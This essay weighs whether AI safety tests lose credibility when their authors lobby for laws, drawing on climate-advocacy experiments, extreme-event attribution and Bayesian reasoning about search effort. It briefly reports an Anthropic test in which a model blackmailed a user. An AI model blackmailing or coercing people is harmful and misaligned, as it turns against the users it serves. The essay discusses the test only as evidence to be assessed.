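# When AI Safety Demonstrations Are Seen as Lobbying for Regulation: The Cost to Credibility

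## Why a policy motive can weaken a demonstration

In April 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who had been the White House's AI "czar" until the previous month, said on the *All-In* podcast that the AI company Anthropic had "clearly reverse engineered" a test in which its model blackmailed a user. In the same conversation, he called the company's new warning about its model's skill at finding software flaws "more on the real side" (transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence*, 2026).

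Both times, Sacks suspected Anthropic of using fear to market its products, but he reached different conclusions. Audiences often also suspect that people who give such warnings want a law passed. Climate scientists, tobacco researchers and biologists faced the question of how much that suspicion lowers belief, and when it should, long before AI companies did.

A safety demonstration is a test, experiment or incident report published to show that a technology can cause a particular harm. Regulatory advocacy means arguing, publicly or privately, for a particular law, rule or restriction. The same people often do both. Anthropic, for example, publishes tests of its models' worst behaviour, and in October 2026 its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that it had shared the text of a draft AI safety bill with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand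 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises the statement. The credibility cost is the loss of belief in a finding or its source that results when an audience sees a policy aim behind the finding. Discounting means giving a finding less weight because of who produced it or why, and it may or may not be justified. Amplification means giving a finding more weight or publicity than its evidence supports because it serves a policy one favours.

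The charge that most often ties a demonstration to a policy aim is regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated firms. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) uses the term only when an outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. In debates about AI, most people mean something narrower, that established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. This idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's work of 1971. Sacks made this charge while still at the White House, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

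The 17 policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly had the opposite worry, that industry would get weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies make them when it suits their interests. An accusation of capture also doesn't have to assume that scientists are insincere. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which preachers support a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they believe in it and illegal sellers support it because they profit from it.

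### Who believes, and what they believe

How much credibility a demonstration loses depends on the audience. Most members of the public cannot inspect a test, so they judge it by what they know of the people who ran it, and many already dislike the product. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. It also quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who attributed AI company heads' warnings to fundraising, self-justification and ego, though the article acknowledged that the warnings might simply be honest. Specialists can read the methods, ask what the researchers left out, and rerun the code if it is released. They can therefore doubt one step of an experiment and still accept the rest.

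Officials have procedures for weighing evidence, and they know that much of what reaches them comes from people who want something. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government dockets about AI. It interprets the comments through two roles: issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, and honest brokers, whose evidence widens it. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which suggests that advocates can still get a hearing. But another study it cites found that, of the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks on the two partisan sides, only 5% of papers were cited by both. Even a careful finding that circulates on one side may therefore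 never reach the other.

A listener can doubt a finding, its author, or the author's whole field, and can doubt one without doubting the others. Sacks accepted Anthropic's cyber warning while still distrusting the company. But he also said that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, so for him each disputed study makes the next one harder to accept. If a listener asks the same question about everyone who reports alarming behaviour in AI models, researchers with no stake in any bill lose credibility because of a campaign they took no part in.

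### Two suspicions about a source

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated the different suspicions an audience can have about a speaker. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main industry threatened to pollute a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side. The experimenters varied whether the lawyer's past ties were to industrial or environmental interests, and whether the crowd consisted of company workers or of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

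When the candidate was a lawyer with an environmental past, participants suspected *knowledge bias*: they thought the candidate was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts. When the candidate gave the speech to environmentalists, participants suspected *reporting bias*: they thought the candidate was insincere and would tell this audience what it wanted to hear, whether or not it was true. In both cases the candidate was less persuasive than one who went against expectation, for instance by telling the company's own workers that the company had to change.

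That comparison is between a predictable speaker and a surprising one, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of being surprising. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a predictable speaker was slightly less credible, but no less persuasive, than one listeners knew nothing about. Participants in the pollution study also began neutral, while many people in a fight over regulation are closer to strong disagreement. Wood predicted that people who strongly disagreed with a message would attribute it to bias whoever delivered it.

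Safety researchers are easily suspected of both knowledge bias and reporting bias. A researcher who entered the field out of worry about AI may see a threat in an ambiguous transcript, which would be knowledge bias. A company that runs fifty tests and publishes only the three frightening ones has a reporting bias, even if all three reports are accurate. The two biases need different remedies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before the company existed. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to win favourable rules. It does not answer the suspicion of knowledge bias, and a sceptic could even take it as a sign that Amodei made up his mind early.

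### A justified discount, in numbers

Some discounting is simply correct reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain risk is real, and then hears of an alarming test result. If the risk is real, a neutral tester who runs one test gets such a result with probability 0.8. If it is not, the tester still gets one with probability 0.1, through a fluke or a misleading set-up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

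(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

Now suppose the tester wants a law and keeps changing the set-up until something alarming appears. The probability of an alarming result is then 0.95 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it is not. The same formula puts the probability that the risk is real at 0.19 / 0.67, or about 28%. The two published results could match word for word, but the second is weaker evidence because the tester would probably have found something alarming even if the risk were not real.

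The motive affects this calculation only indirectly, by leading the reader to suspect selective reporting and a high *search effort*, the number of set-ups, prompts or analyses that the tester tried before the published result appeared. Nine independent tries, each with a 0.1 chance of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm about 61% of the time, so the figure of 0.6 is plausible. A result would deserve much the same skepticism if a tester with no political motive had tried nine set-ups and reported only the alarming one.

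| How the tester works | Chance of an alarm if the risk is real | Chance of an alarm if it is not | Belief after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, one test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 67% |
| Tries until something alarming appears | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Reader cannot tell which of these two, and thinks them equally likely | 0.875 | 0.35 | 38% |
| Wants a law, but fixed a fair protocol in advance | 0.80 | 0.10 | 67% |
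| Wants a law, and fixed a protocol that leans towards alarm | 0.80 | 0.15 | 57% |

The middle row shows how this affects an honest researcher who ran a single fair test but cannot prove it. A reader who reasons correctly will arrive at an estimate of 38%, although the evidence justified 67%. Testers can remove most of this discount, whatever their politics, by specifying beforehand how many set-ups they will try and what will count as alarming, and by committing to publish whatever happens. Some of the discount may remain, because a tester who wants a law may design the protocol around scenarios in which a harmless system looks bad.

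If an advocate searches hard for the harm, finds nothing and says so, belief in the risk should fall from 20% to about 3%, compared with about 5% after a neutral tester runs one test and finds nothing. An advocate's failure to find the harm is therefore more reassuring than a neutral party's, provided that the advocate would publish it.

### When the motive is no argument

Even at 28%, the reader believes in the risk more than before the test. An alarming result should lower that belief below its starting point only if such results are more likely when the danger is unreal than when it is real, and it is hard to think of a tester for whom that holds. Concluding that a finding is false because the testers want a law is therefore a fallacy, which logicians call a circumstantial ad hominem. A motive is evidence about how a result came about, so it adds little once the reader can see that from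 logs, code or a replication by someone else. The same argument would also discredit people who would gain from having no law, since they have motives too. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, the only one of deep learning's three "godfathers" who says he is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

The fallacy still persuades people. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students and, in a second experiment, 199 adults a series of scientific claims, each with an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist seemed to do as much damage as attacks on the evidence, and alleging a conflict of interest seemed to do as much as alleging fraud. By the reasoning above, the last result is out of proportion, because fraud can make the data worthless, while a conflict of interest only raises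 the chance of a slanted search.

The damage to credibility may fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but over time stopped connecting the content with its source. This kind of forgetting would weaken the discount whether or not it was deserved.

### "Can happen" and "does happen"

Many quarrels over demonstrations are about what the authors claimed. One sound case is enough to show that a harmful behaviour can occur under some conditions, which is an existence claim. A rate claim, that the behaviour occurs with a stated frequency in ordinary conditions, needs a sample that resembles ordinary use, so a figure from a laboratory scenario cannot establish it. The Next Web (2026) noted that the blackmail test's headline figure of 96% is not a real-world prevalence rate. Anthropic describes its later scenarios in existence terms,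 as "early warning signs" and not real-world incidents.

Sacks argued in April that if the blackmail result were a likely outcome, examples would have appeared "in the wild" within a year. That argument has some force against a claim about how often the behaviour occurs, depending on how well anyone would have noticed and reported such cases, but almost none against a claim that it can occur. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if 3,000 ordinary uses, sampled at random, show no case of a behaviour, one can be about 95% confident that it occurs less than once in a thousand uses, but cannot conclude that it never occurs.

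A long search also does far more harm to a claim about how often a behaviour occurs than to a claim that it can occur. A rate taken from the last of two hundred tries would be unreliable, but that last case could still be good evidence that the behaviour exists, so long as it shows the behaviour itself and is not an artefact of the set-up. How easily outsiders can check this varies a great deal. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon whether a software flaw lets an attacker in. If checking cuts the chance of a false alarm to one in a thousand per try, a reader who thought the claim 20% likely should consider it about 96% likely after an alarm, even if there were nine tries. It is much harder to confirm whether a model "schemed" or played along with a story, so a long search leaves more room for doubt in that case.

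A policy aim gives both sides a reason to blur this distinction. Laws impose burdens, and a bare possibility justifies them only when the harm would be very grave, so an advocate has a reason to say "does" when the evidence shows only "can". An opponent has a reason to refute a rate that nobody claimed and then treat the existence claim as refuted too.

### Warnings that cost something

The mayoral candidate who told company workers what they did not want to hear gained credibility because there was no obvious selfish reason to say it. Psychologists call this the augmentation principle. When a person acts against a known pressure, observers attribute more of the act to the facts. Similarly, a costly signal is an act that supports a warning because someone who did not believe the warning would have to give up a lot to do it. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI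 in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He then founded a nonprofit that warns about AI. Few people would risk that much money for a danger they thought imaginary. The sacrifice shows sincerity, which counters the suspicion of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias, because sincere people can be wrong even when they give up a lot for their beliefs.

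It is harder to tell whether a company loses or gains by warning about its own technology. Holding back a model forgoes sales, but, as Axios observed, a reputation for building something dangerously powerful can help with fundraising. A firm that asks for rules on itself likewise seems to be acting against its own interest, but critics can reply that the rules would protect it from smaller rivals. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's response that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and give smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or a certain spending on training. Kahn grants that large firms generally find compliance easier. Whether Anthropic's support for a bill is a costly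 signal therefore depends on which firms the bill covers and what compliance would cost each of them relative to its size, which readers can look up without judging Amodei's sincerity.

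## Climate scientists who advocate: what experiments found

Many climate scientists stay out of policy debates because they expect to lose credibility by joining them. In a 2024 survey by Dablander and colleagues, 29% of scientists said they engaged in advocacy, while 58% were willing to. For years the evidence for this fear was mostly anecdotal. Researchers have since tested it by showing members of the public nearly identical messages, some with advocacy and some without, and comparing how much readers believe the speaker. They mostly found that scientists lost little or no credibility by supporting a climate policy. The losses were much larger when the speaker sided with a political party and the reader supported the other one.

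### Six Facebook posts by an invented scientist

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran one of the first tests to use concrete examples of advocacy, which they published in 2017. Krisch reported in *The Science of Science Advocacy* that 1,235 Americans took part. Each read a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station, according to IFLScience. They then saw one Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview about climate change.

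The press release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post. In each, Wilson did one of the following: reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, weighed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action without naming a policy, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants, or called for more nuclear plants. Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility. Eos, which covered the results before publication, described the loss as slight. Kotcher's team suggested that some readers wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, and so reasonably doubted a scientist who proposed it as a solution. If so, those readers doubted Wilson's competence rather than his motives.

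A study of this size could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. If the team divided participants evenly, about 206 people read each post. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average), but only about a 30% chance of detecting a gap half as large. A loss confined to conservatives would have been harder to detect. If they made up a third of the sample, about 70 of them read each post, and the gap would have had to be nearly half a standard deviation for the same 80% chance of detection. One member of the team wrote in The Conversation that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated.

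The advocacy was also mild. Participants saw only a post about an interview, and they rated all six statements as more scientific than political. The team did not test partisan statements, op-eds, rallies, civil disobedience or statements by an institution in its own name. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

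### Which policy the scientist supports

The nuclear result suggested that the policy might matter more than the act of advocating. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece, attributed to Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another also called for a law that few people would object to, and a third called for a more controversial one. For flu, the mild law would put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial law would make every American get a yearly flu shot.

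Advocating compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But advocating limits on coastal building raised it by 0.26 points, even though readers also rated that proposal as more controversial than the mild alternative. The controversial climate proposal made no measurable difference, and the mild one, tax rebates for solar panels, raised his credibility by 0.30 points, according to the corrected figures in Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019). Controversy alone therefore doesn't predict a loss of credibility. Beall and colleagues suspect that the effect also depends on how many people feel a rule would affect them personally, since everyone can get a flu shot but few people own land by the sea.

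The researchers also asked readers why they thought Wilson had written the piece. Readers who thought he wanted to persuade people to act found him slightly more credible on flu and climate, and no less credible on the other two topics. Those who thought he was promoting himself found him less credible on all four. These are correlations, because the researchers could not assign readers' beliefs about his motives. Readers who already disliked Wilson may have been more inclined to think he was promoting himself.

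In an earlier experiment, Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some participants to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform and others to believe that they mostly want to persuade. A persuasive message increased trust among participants who expected persuasion and reduced it among those who expected information. This suggests that a policy aim harms trust more when it surprises the audience than when the speaker has been open about it.

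### Pielke's four roles and the Dutch garden study

Researchers in this field often borrow their categories from Roger Pielke Jr., whose 2007 book *The Honest Broker* describes four roles for scientists in policy. A *pure scientist* presents findings without regard to any decision. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that other people ask. An *issue advocate* argues for one choice, and an *honest broker* sets out several choices. Tran and colleagues applied the last two roles to public comments on AI. Wilson's post about a recent finding fits the pure scientist, his post on pros and cons fits the honest broker, and his posts on coal and nuclear power fit the issue advocate.

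*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a science arbiter with an issue advocate in an experiment. In January 2025, 996 Dutch adults read an invented professor's answer to a question about the climate effects of tiled and green gardens. The arbiter gave only facts, while the advocate also told readers to get rid of their tiles, said the government should do more to encourage greening, and mentioned having removed the tiles at home.

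Both versions averaged above five out of seven for credibility, with the advocate rated slightly higher. The reported significance level (p = 0.005) and the group sizes imply a gap of about 0.16 points. Kotcher's study would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small. The advocate's lead was largest on "sensitive", with no measurable lead on expertise or trustworthiness. Readers of the advocate's version were no more likely to feel called to act.

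The cause of this small gain is unclear, because the advocate's text was also more personal and expressed more uncertainty. The text was about plants in gardens, which few people oppose, and fewer than 40% of the advocate's readers thought personal views had shaped it. People with little concern about climate change tended to rate the advocate slightly below the arbiter, while people with more concern did the opposite. The paper discloses that Van Sebille is an ambassador for the website that supplied the original text. The team had predicted no difference and registered that prediction in advance.

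### What the public says it wants, and Büntgen's objection

When asked directly, most people approve of advocacy in principle. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, surveyed 884 Germans and Americans and 1,107 climate researchers. According to a co-author in Scientific American's *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates*, about 70% of Germans and 74% of Americans said climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. When the question named carbon taxes, support fell to 51% and 62%, and most respondents did not want scientists to join protests. American researchers were warier than the American public, with 59% in favour of advocating specific policies.

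Respondents thought a scientist who openly supported climate policies was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. They seem to suspect bias in what the scientist believes (knowledge bias) more than in what the scientist reports (reporting bias). This could still be a serious loss for someone presenting an experiment, because outsiders who cannot see how a researcher chose the scenarios have to rely on the researcher's objectivity.

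The geographer Ulf Büntgen argued in 2024 that climate science and climate activism should stay separate. One common argument for this is that activism damages public trust, which experiments can test. Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe replied in the same journal that neutrality is a myth, and Cologna and colleagues had already concluded that scientists' anxieties about credibility "may be misplaced". For ordinary climate policies, the evidence mostly goes against the argument about trust. But Büntgen also objected that scholars should have no prior interest in how their studies turn out. Surveys of readers cannot settle that objection, which concerns the quality of the research, because the public may well go on trusting an advocate whose work has become slanted.

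### When the scientist takes a party's side

Social media lets the public see scientists' politics much more directly. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tracked 97,737 US academics on Twitter from 2016 to 2022 and used language models to classify their posts on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality. In that period, 44% of the academics took a side on at least one of these issues, compared with 7% of ordinary US users.

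To measure how political posting affects academics' credibility, the researchers asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented academics each. They randomly varied the academics' gender, field, seniority and university, and conveyed each one's politics through a Twitter biography and a real tweet. The table shows the change in credibility compared with a politically neutral academic.

| Academic's apparent politics | All readers | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
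|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Most of the penalty came from readers with opposing political views. A second sample of 2,000 people produced nearly the same results, and an academic whose field matched the subject of the tweet did no better. The difference between 39% and 11% is less certain than the general pattern because each political profile came with a tweet on a different subject, and some of the difference may reflect what the tweets claimed. In a separate survey, 128 scientists predicted on average that political posting would reduce trust by 30%, but the measured loss was 16.6%.

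Another test by Alabrese and colleagues more closely resembles a safety demonstration, because the speaker reported research. Republican readers found an economist 12% less credible for sharing a study of how policies harm migrants' health than for sharing work on economic theory. Adding "advocate for equality" to the economist's biography increased the penalty by about 5%, and adding "proud patriot" reduced it by about as much. Democratic readers found the economist 8.6% more credible for sharing the migration study. In this test, the subject of the research mattered more to Republicans than the economist's declared politics, so an economist who avoided all political signalling would still have faced most of the penalty.

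All of these speakers were invented individuals. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested a real organisation, the journal *Nature*, which had endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement summary lowered trust by 0.85 standard deviations on whether *Nature* was well informed and by 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. Biden supporters' trust rose by 0.11 on the first measure and did not clearly change on the second.

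The distrust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Reading about the endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article from 37% to 23%. The endorsement had no clear effect on participants' views of Biden or Trump. Trump supporters who had read about it were also not measurably less likely to accept human-caused climate change after seeing a statement attributed to *Nature* on the scientific consensus. People can evidently lose trust in a source without changing their minds about a claim, at least when they have heard the claim many times before.

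### Why the results differ

What the speaker endorsed explains much of the disagreement. A general call for action did not measurably reduce Wilson's credibility, and endorsing a specific law reduced it for some laws but not others. Endorsing a candidate or sounding like a party activist reduced credibility far more. Readers who disagree with a scientist about coal plants may still think the scientist is doing a scientist's job, but that is harder to believe when the scientist seems to be campaigning for the other side.

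Averages can also hide a loss. In Zhang's study, the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust that US scientists in general were well informed by 0.13 standard deviations, while Biden supporters' trust rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05. Because the sample had more Biden supporters, the average change across both groups comes to about −0.02, which is close to zero. A researcher who reported only that average would miss the loss among the people who already trusted scientists least. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Beall and colleagues checked whether readers' ideology accounted for their mixed results and found that it did not.

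Endorsing a specific law may also do a kind of damage that most of these experiments did not measure. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay described *solution aversion*, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy. In their research, Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of warming when it came with a free-market remedy than when it came with government regulation. Reasoning from "I don't want this law" to "the danger can't be that serious" is a mistake, because a remedy's drawbacks are no evidence about whether the danger exists. Unlike discounting a source, solution aversion can affect readers who have no suspicion of the speaker. Kotcher's and Beall's teams could have missed it because they measured belief in Wilson, not belief in the danger.

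Leaving out the remedy may not help much, because readers can often guess which law a risk would justify. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, showed 808 Americans opinion pieces in which Wilson described a risk but proposed no remedy. The choice of risk alone sometimes changed what readers thought of his politics. The effect was clearest among liberals, whose view of his politics changed most when he warned about marijuana, a risk that conservatives tend to take more seriously.

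### From one scientist to an organisation with an experiment

Dr Wilson had no company behind him and no record for critics to search, whereas readers judge everything an organisation publishes partly by what they already know about it. Personal conduct also affects credibility. Van Sebille and colleagues cite work by Attari, Krantz and Weber, who found that climate researchers with an allegedly large carbon footprint were much less credible and won less support for the policies they recommended. A company that warns about a technology while selling it is open to a similar charge of hypocrisy, which never arose for Wilson.

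Beall and colleagues acknowledge that their participants read a short extract with no message opposing Wilson's, whereas an organisation that backs a contested bill can expect opponents to point out its motives every time it publishes a result. On the other hand, participants in these experiments had no methods, data or code to inspect, while specialists reading a published safety test may be able to inspect all three. The experiments can't show how much of the lost credibility such checks would restore, and none of them involved a warning about AI.

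Most participants were also ordinary members of the public, who rarely decide what happens to a bill. Alabrese and colleagues recruited the closest group to a professional audience, 135 journalists. The journalists rated a strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one, and a strongly Democratic scientist only 5% less credible. Since 62% of the journalists were liberal, this looks like the same partisan pattern found among the public. It gives little reason to expect that people who work with evidence professionally would be unaffected by a scientist's politics.

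*Nature* is the closest match to an organisation that publishes evidence and takes a political position, but the trust it lost is a poor estimate of what a company would lose by supporting an AI bill. A company might lose less, because endorsing a presidential candidate, as *Nature* did, is more partisan than supporting most bills. But a company might also start with less trust, because *Nature* had great prestige, and attract more suspicion, because it would be asking for rules on its own products.

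How much the audience already knows should also matter. Zhang found that trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality therefore stands to lose the most trust from its first political act. One that has lobbied openly for years may lose little each time it supports another bill, because its opponents already trust it less.

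## Climate research produced for a policy fight

The scientists in these experiments added policy opinions to existing research. In two real cases, the people behind the research had a legal or political use in mind from the start. Extreme event attribution, which estimates how much climate change altered the odds of a particular heatwave or flood, grew out of a physicist's question about lawsuits. Five people chosen by the Energy Secretary wrote the US Energy Department's July 2025 climate report, which came out alongside a proposal to repeal the finding that US greenhouse gas rules rest on. Critics have said that the science in both cases was tailored to its intended use.

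### A flood in two simulated worlds

In January 2003, as floodwater reached the kitchen door, the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen wrote *Liability for climate change* for *Nature*. He asked whether anyone could ever be sued for damaging the climate (Allen, 2003), and a Taipei Times (2021) feature traces the whole field to that question.

Allen later worked on a study of an earlier flood. *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales* (Pall, Aina and colleagues, 2011) examined the floods of autumn 2000. The researchers ran a climate model several thousand times, sometimes with the real conditions of that autumn and sometimes with conditions as they might have been without human greenhouse gas emissions. They fed the simulated rain into a model of river run-off and counted how often severe floods occurred in each case. Because nobody can observe the world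 without emissions, they gave the increase in risk as a range. Emissions had raised the risk of flooding by over 20% in nine-tenths of the results, and by over 90% in two-thirds.

A court would want to know what share of the risk came from emissions. If p₁ is the chance of the flood with emissions and p₀ the chance without them, that share is 1 − p₀/p₁. A 20% rise in risk gives a share of 17%, a 90% rise gives 47%, and a doubling gives 50%. Civil courts often ask whether a cause was more likely than not to be responsible, which means a share above 50%. The flood result came near that threshold without clearly crossing it. Allen and colleagues had found a stronger effect for the 2003 European heatwave. Emissions had at least doubled its risk, and more likely quadrupled it, which implies a share of 50% to 75%. Allen said at the time that the share was nearing the level at which "a court might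 find the emitters responsible" (Resilience, *Climate change culprits could face court*, 2004).

The answer also depends on how researchers frame the question. After Russia's heatwave of 2010, one team called it mainly natural and another concluded that climate change had made it five times more likely. Friederike Otto, then a new researcher in Allen's group, and the Dutch climate scientist Geert Jan van Oldenborgh showed that both were right. The first team had asked how much of the heat came from warming, and the second had asked how much more often such heat now occurs. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve, and warming has moved the curve up by half a standard deviation. Warming then accounts for only a sixth of the excess heat in a summer three standard deviations above the old average, but it makes a summer at least that hot about 4.6 times as likely. An advocate could accurately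 quote whichever number was more useful.

### "With the courts in mind"

Otto and van Oldenborgh later founded World Weather Attribution, which publishes results within a week or two of a disaster, after someone from Climate Central, a US nonprofit, asked whether they could work faster. The founders have been open about who wanted the results. Van Oldenborgh recalled that at a 2012 workshop in Oxford, almost every profession said it had no use for attribution, except lawyers and journalists. Allen told Adam and Hirsch (2008) that there could be a rush to the courts within a decade. Otto has said that event attribution, unlike other branches of science, was "originally suggested with the courts in mind".

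That last remark now circulates mostly through critics. Roger Pielke, who also described the honest broker and the issue advocate, quotes it in *Weather Attribution Alchemy* to support the charge that attribution is "tactical science", research done to serve legal and political ends. He grants that tactical science need not be bad science and reasonably asks only that people examine it more closely. Others have gone further. According to *Climate lawsuits are using old science* (2021), a spokesman for Energy in Depth, a campaign run by an oil producers' association, said that Otto's team had done its studies specifically to support lawsuits. e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel companies finally accept the climate crisis* reports that lawyers for the German energy company RWE gave a court printouts of Otto's tweets, including one that called climate lawsuits "interesting", to argue that Otto was too partial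 to serve as the court's expert.

Attribution science was slow to appear in lawsuits, even though it was supposedly built for them. In 2021 Rupert Stuart-Smith, Otto and others reviewed 73 climate cases and found that 73% cited no peer-reviewed evidence linking the defendants' emissions to the plaintiffs' injuries. Energy in Depth pointed out, fairly, that a foundation which supports climate litigation had helped pay for the review. The finding reflected badly on the plaintiffs whom the foundation wanted to help, which suggests some independence, but only weakly, because it also promoted the researchers' own methods.

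### What the protocol fixes, and what it leaves open

Otto answered the charge of bias by saying that the group's methods "are all published many times over" and that its data is freely available. In Physics Today's *Friederike Otto assesses the role of climate change in extreme weather events* (2026), Otto said that the team also writes up its rapid findings for peer review later and submits new methods separately. This doesn't fully answer the objection that most people hear a result before any reviewer has seen it. But reviewers have less left to catch when a rapid study uses a method that has already passed review.

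The group's rules for choosing events are more relevant to search effort. A flood qualifies if it killed more than 100 people, affected more than a million or led to a state of emergency. The group drew up these criteria with the Red Cross, and they concern human suffering, not whether climate change is a likely cause. But between 3 and 12 events qualify each week, and the team meets on Fridays to decide which to study. Of roughly 150 to 620 candidates a year, the group studied 28 in 2025. It gives priority to neglected regions and to hazards with little existing evidence, which is not an obvious way to find easy positives. Still, a sceptic can fairly say that people choose the events and set each event's boundaries after the disaster, as when the team began its study of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires by drawing a trapezoid on a map.

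Climate change was a significant factor in 25 of the 30 events the group studied in 2024 and in 23 of the 28 in 2025. The other five in 2025 were inconclusive, which is weaker than finding no influence. A clearer counterexample is the 2014–15 drought in southeastern Brazil, which the group blamed more on population growth and water use than on climate change. Publishing such results makes the positive ones more believable, because it shows that the group will report findings that don't help plaintiffs. The totals are weak evidence about disasters in general, since the group studied at most a fifth of those that qualified, although headlines can make them sound like overall rates.

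Pielke also objects to the content of attribution research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for the UN, traditionally looks for a long-term trend in a type of weather before looking for its cause. Pielke says this approach has found increases in heatwaves and heavy rain, but not in hurricanes, floods, tornadoes or drought, and that advocates turned to single events because the trends disappointed them. Attribution can indeed produce a number where no trend is visible, by relying more on models, so the number's accuracy depends on the quality of those models. Pielke also quotes a statement from a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report that the usefulness of these methods for assessing risk is "subject to debate". Otto and several colleagues helped write that report, which elsewhere describes event attribution as "an important line of evidence" for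 changes in regional extremes.

The two sides agree more on this point than their rhetoric suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Science Behind the Headlines*, a defence of the field by a US advocacy group, likewise reports relatively high confidence for heatwaves and lower confidence for hurricanes and floods. A reader therefore has good reason, based on the content of the studies, to give a rapid hurricane study less weight than a heatwave study.

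### Five authors chosen by the Energy Secretary

The Energy Department's report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, questioned how severe global warming is. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose all five members of the Climate Working Group that wrote it: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, who had all publicly disputed mainstream views on climate change. He chose them shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

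In their preface, the five wrote that they had accepted on condition that no official would edit their text. This condition protects a report from an official who wants to change its conclusions, but offers little protection against one who picks authors whose conclusions are predictable. These authors were likely to write a sceptical report whether or not the danger was small, so its overall conclusion was weak evidence about the danger. Specific arguments in it could still be right, and critics had to answer them one by one.

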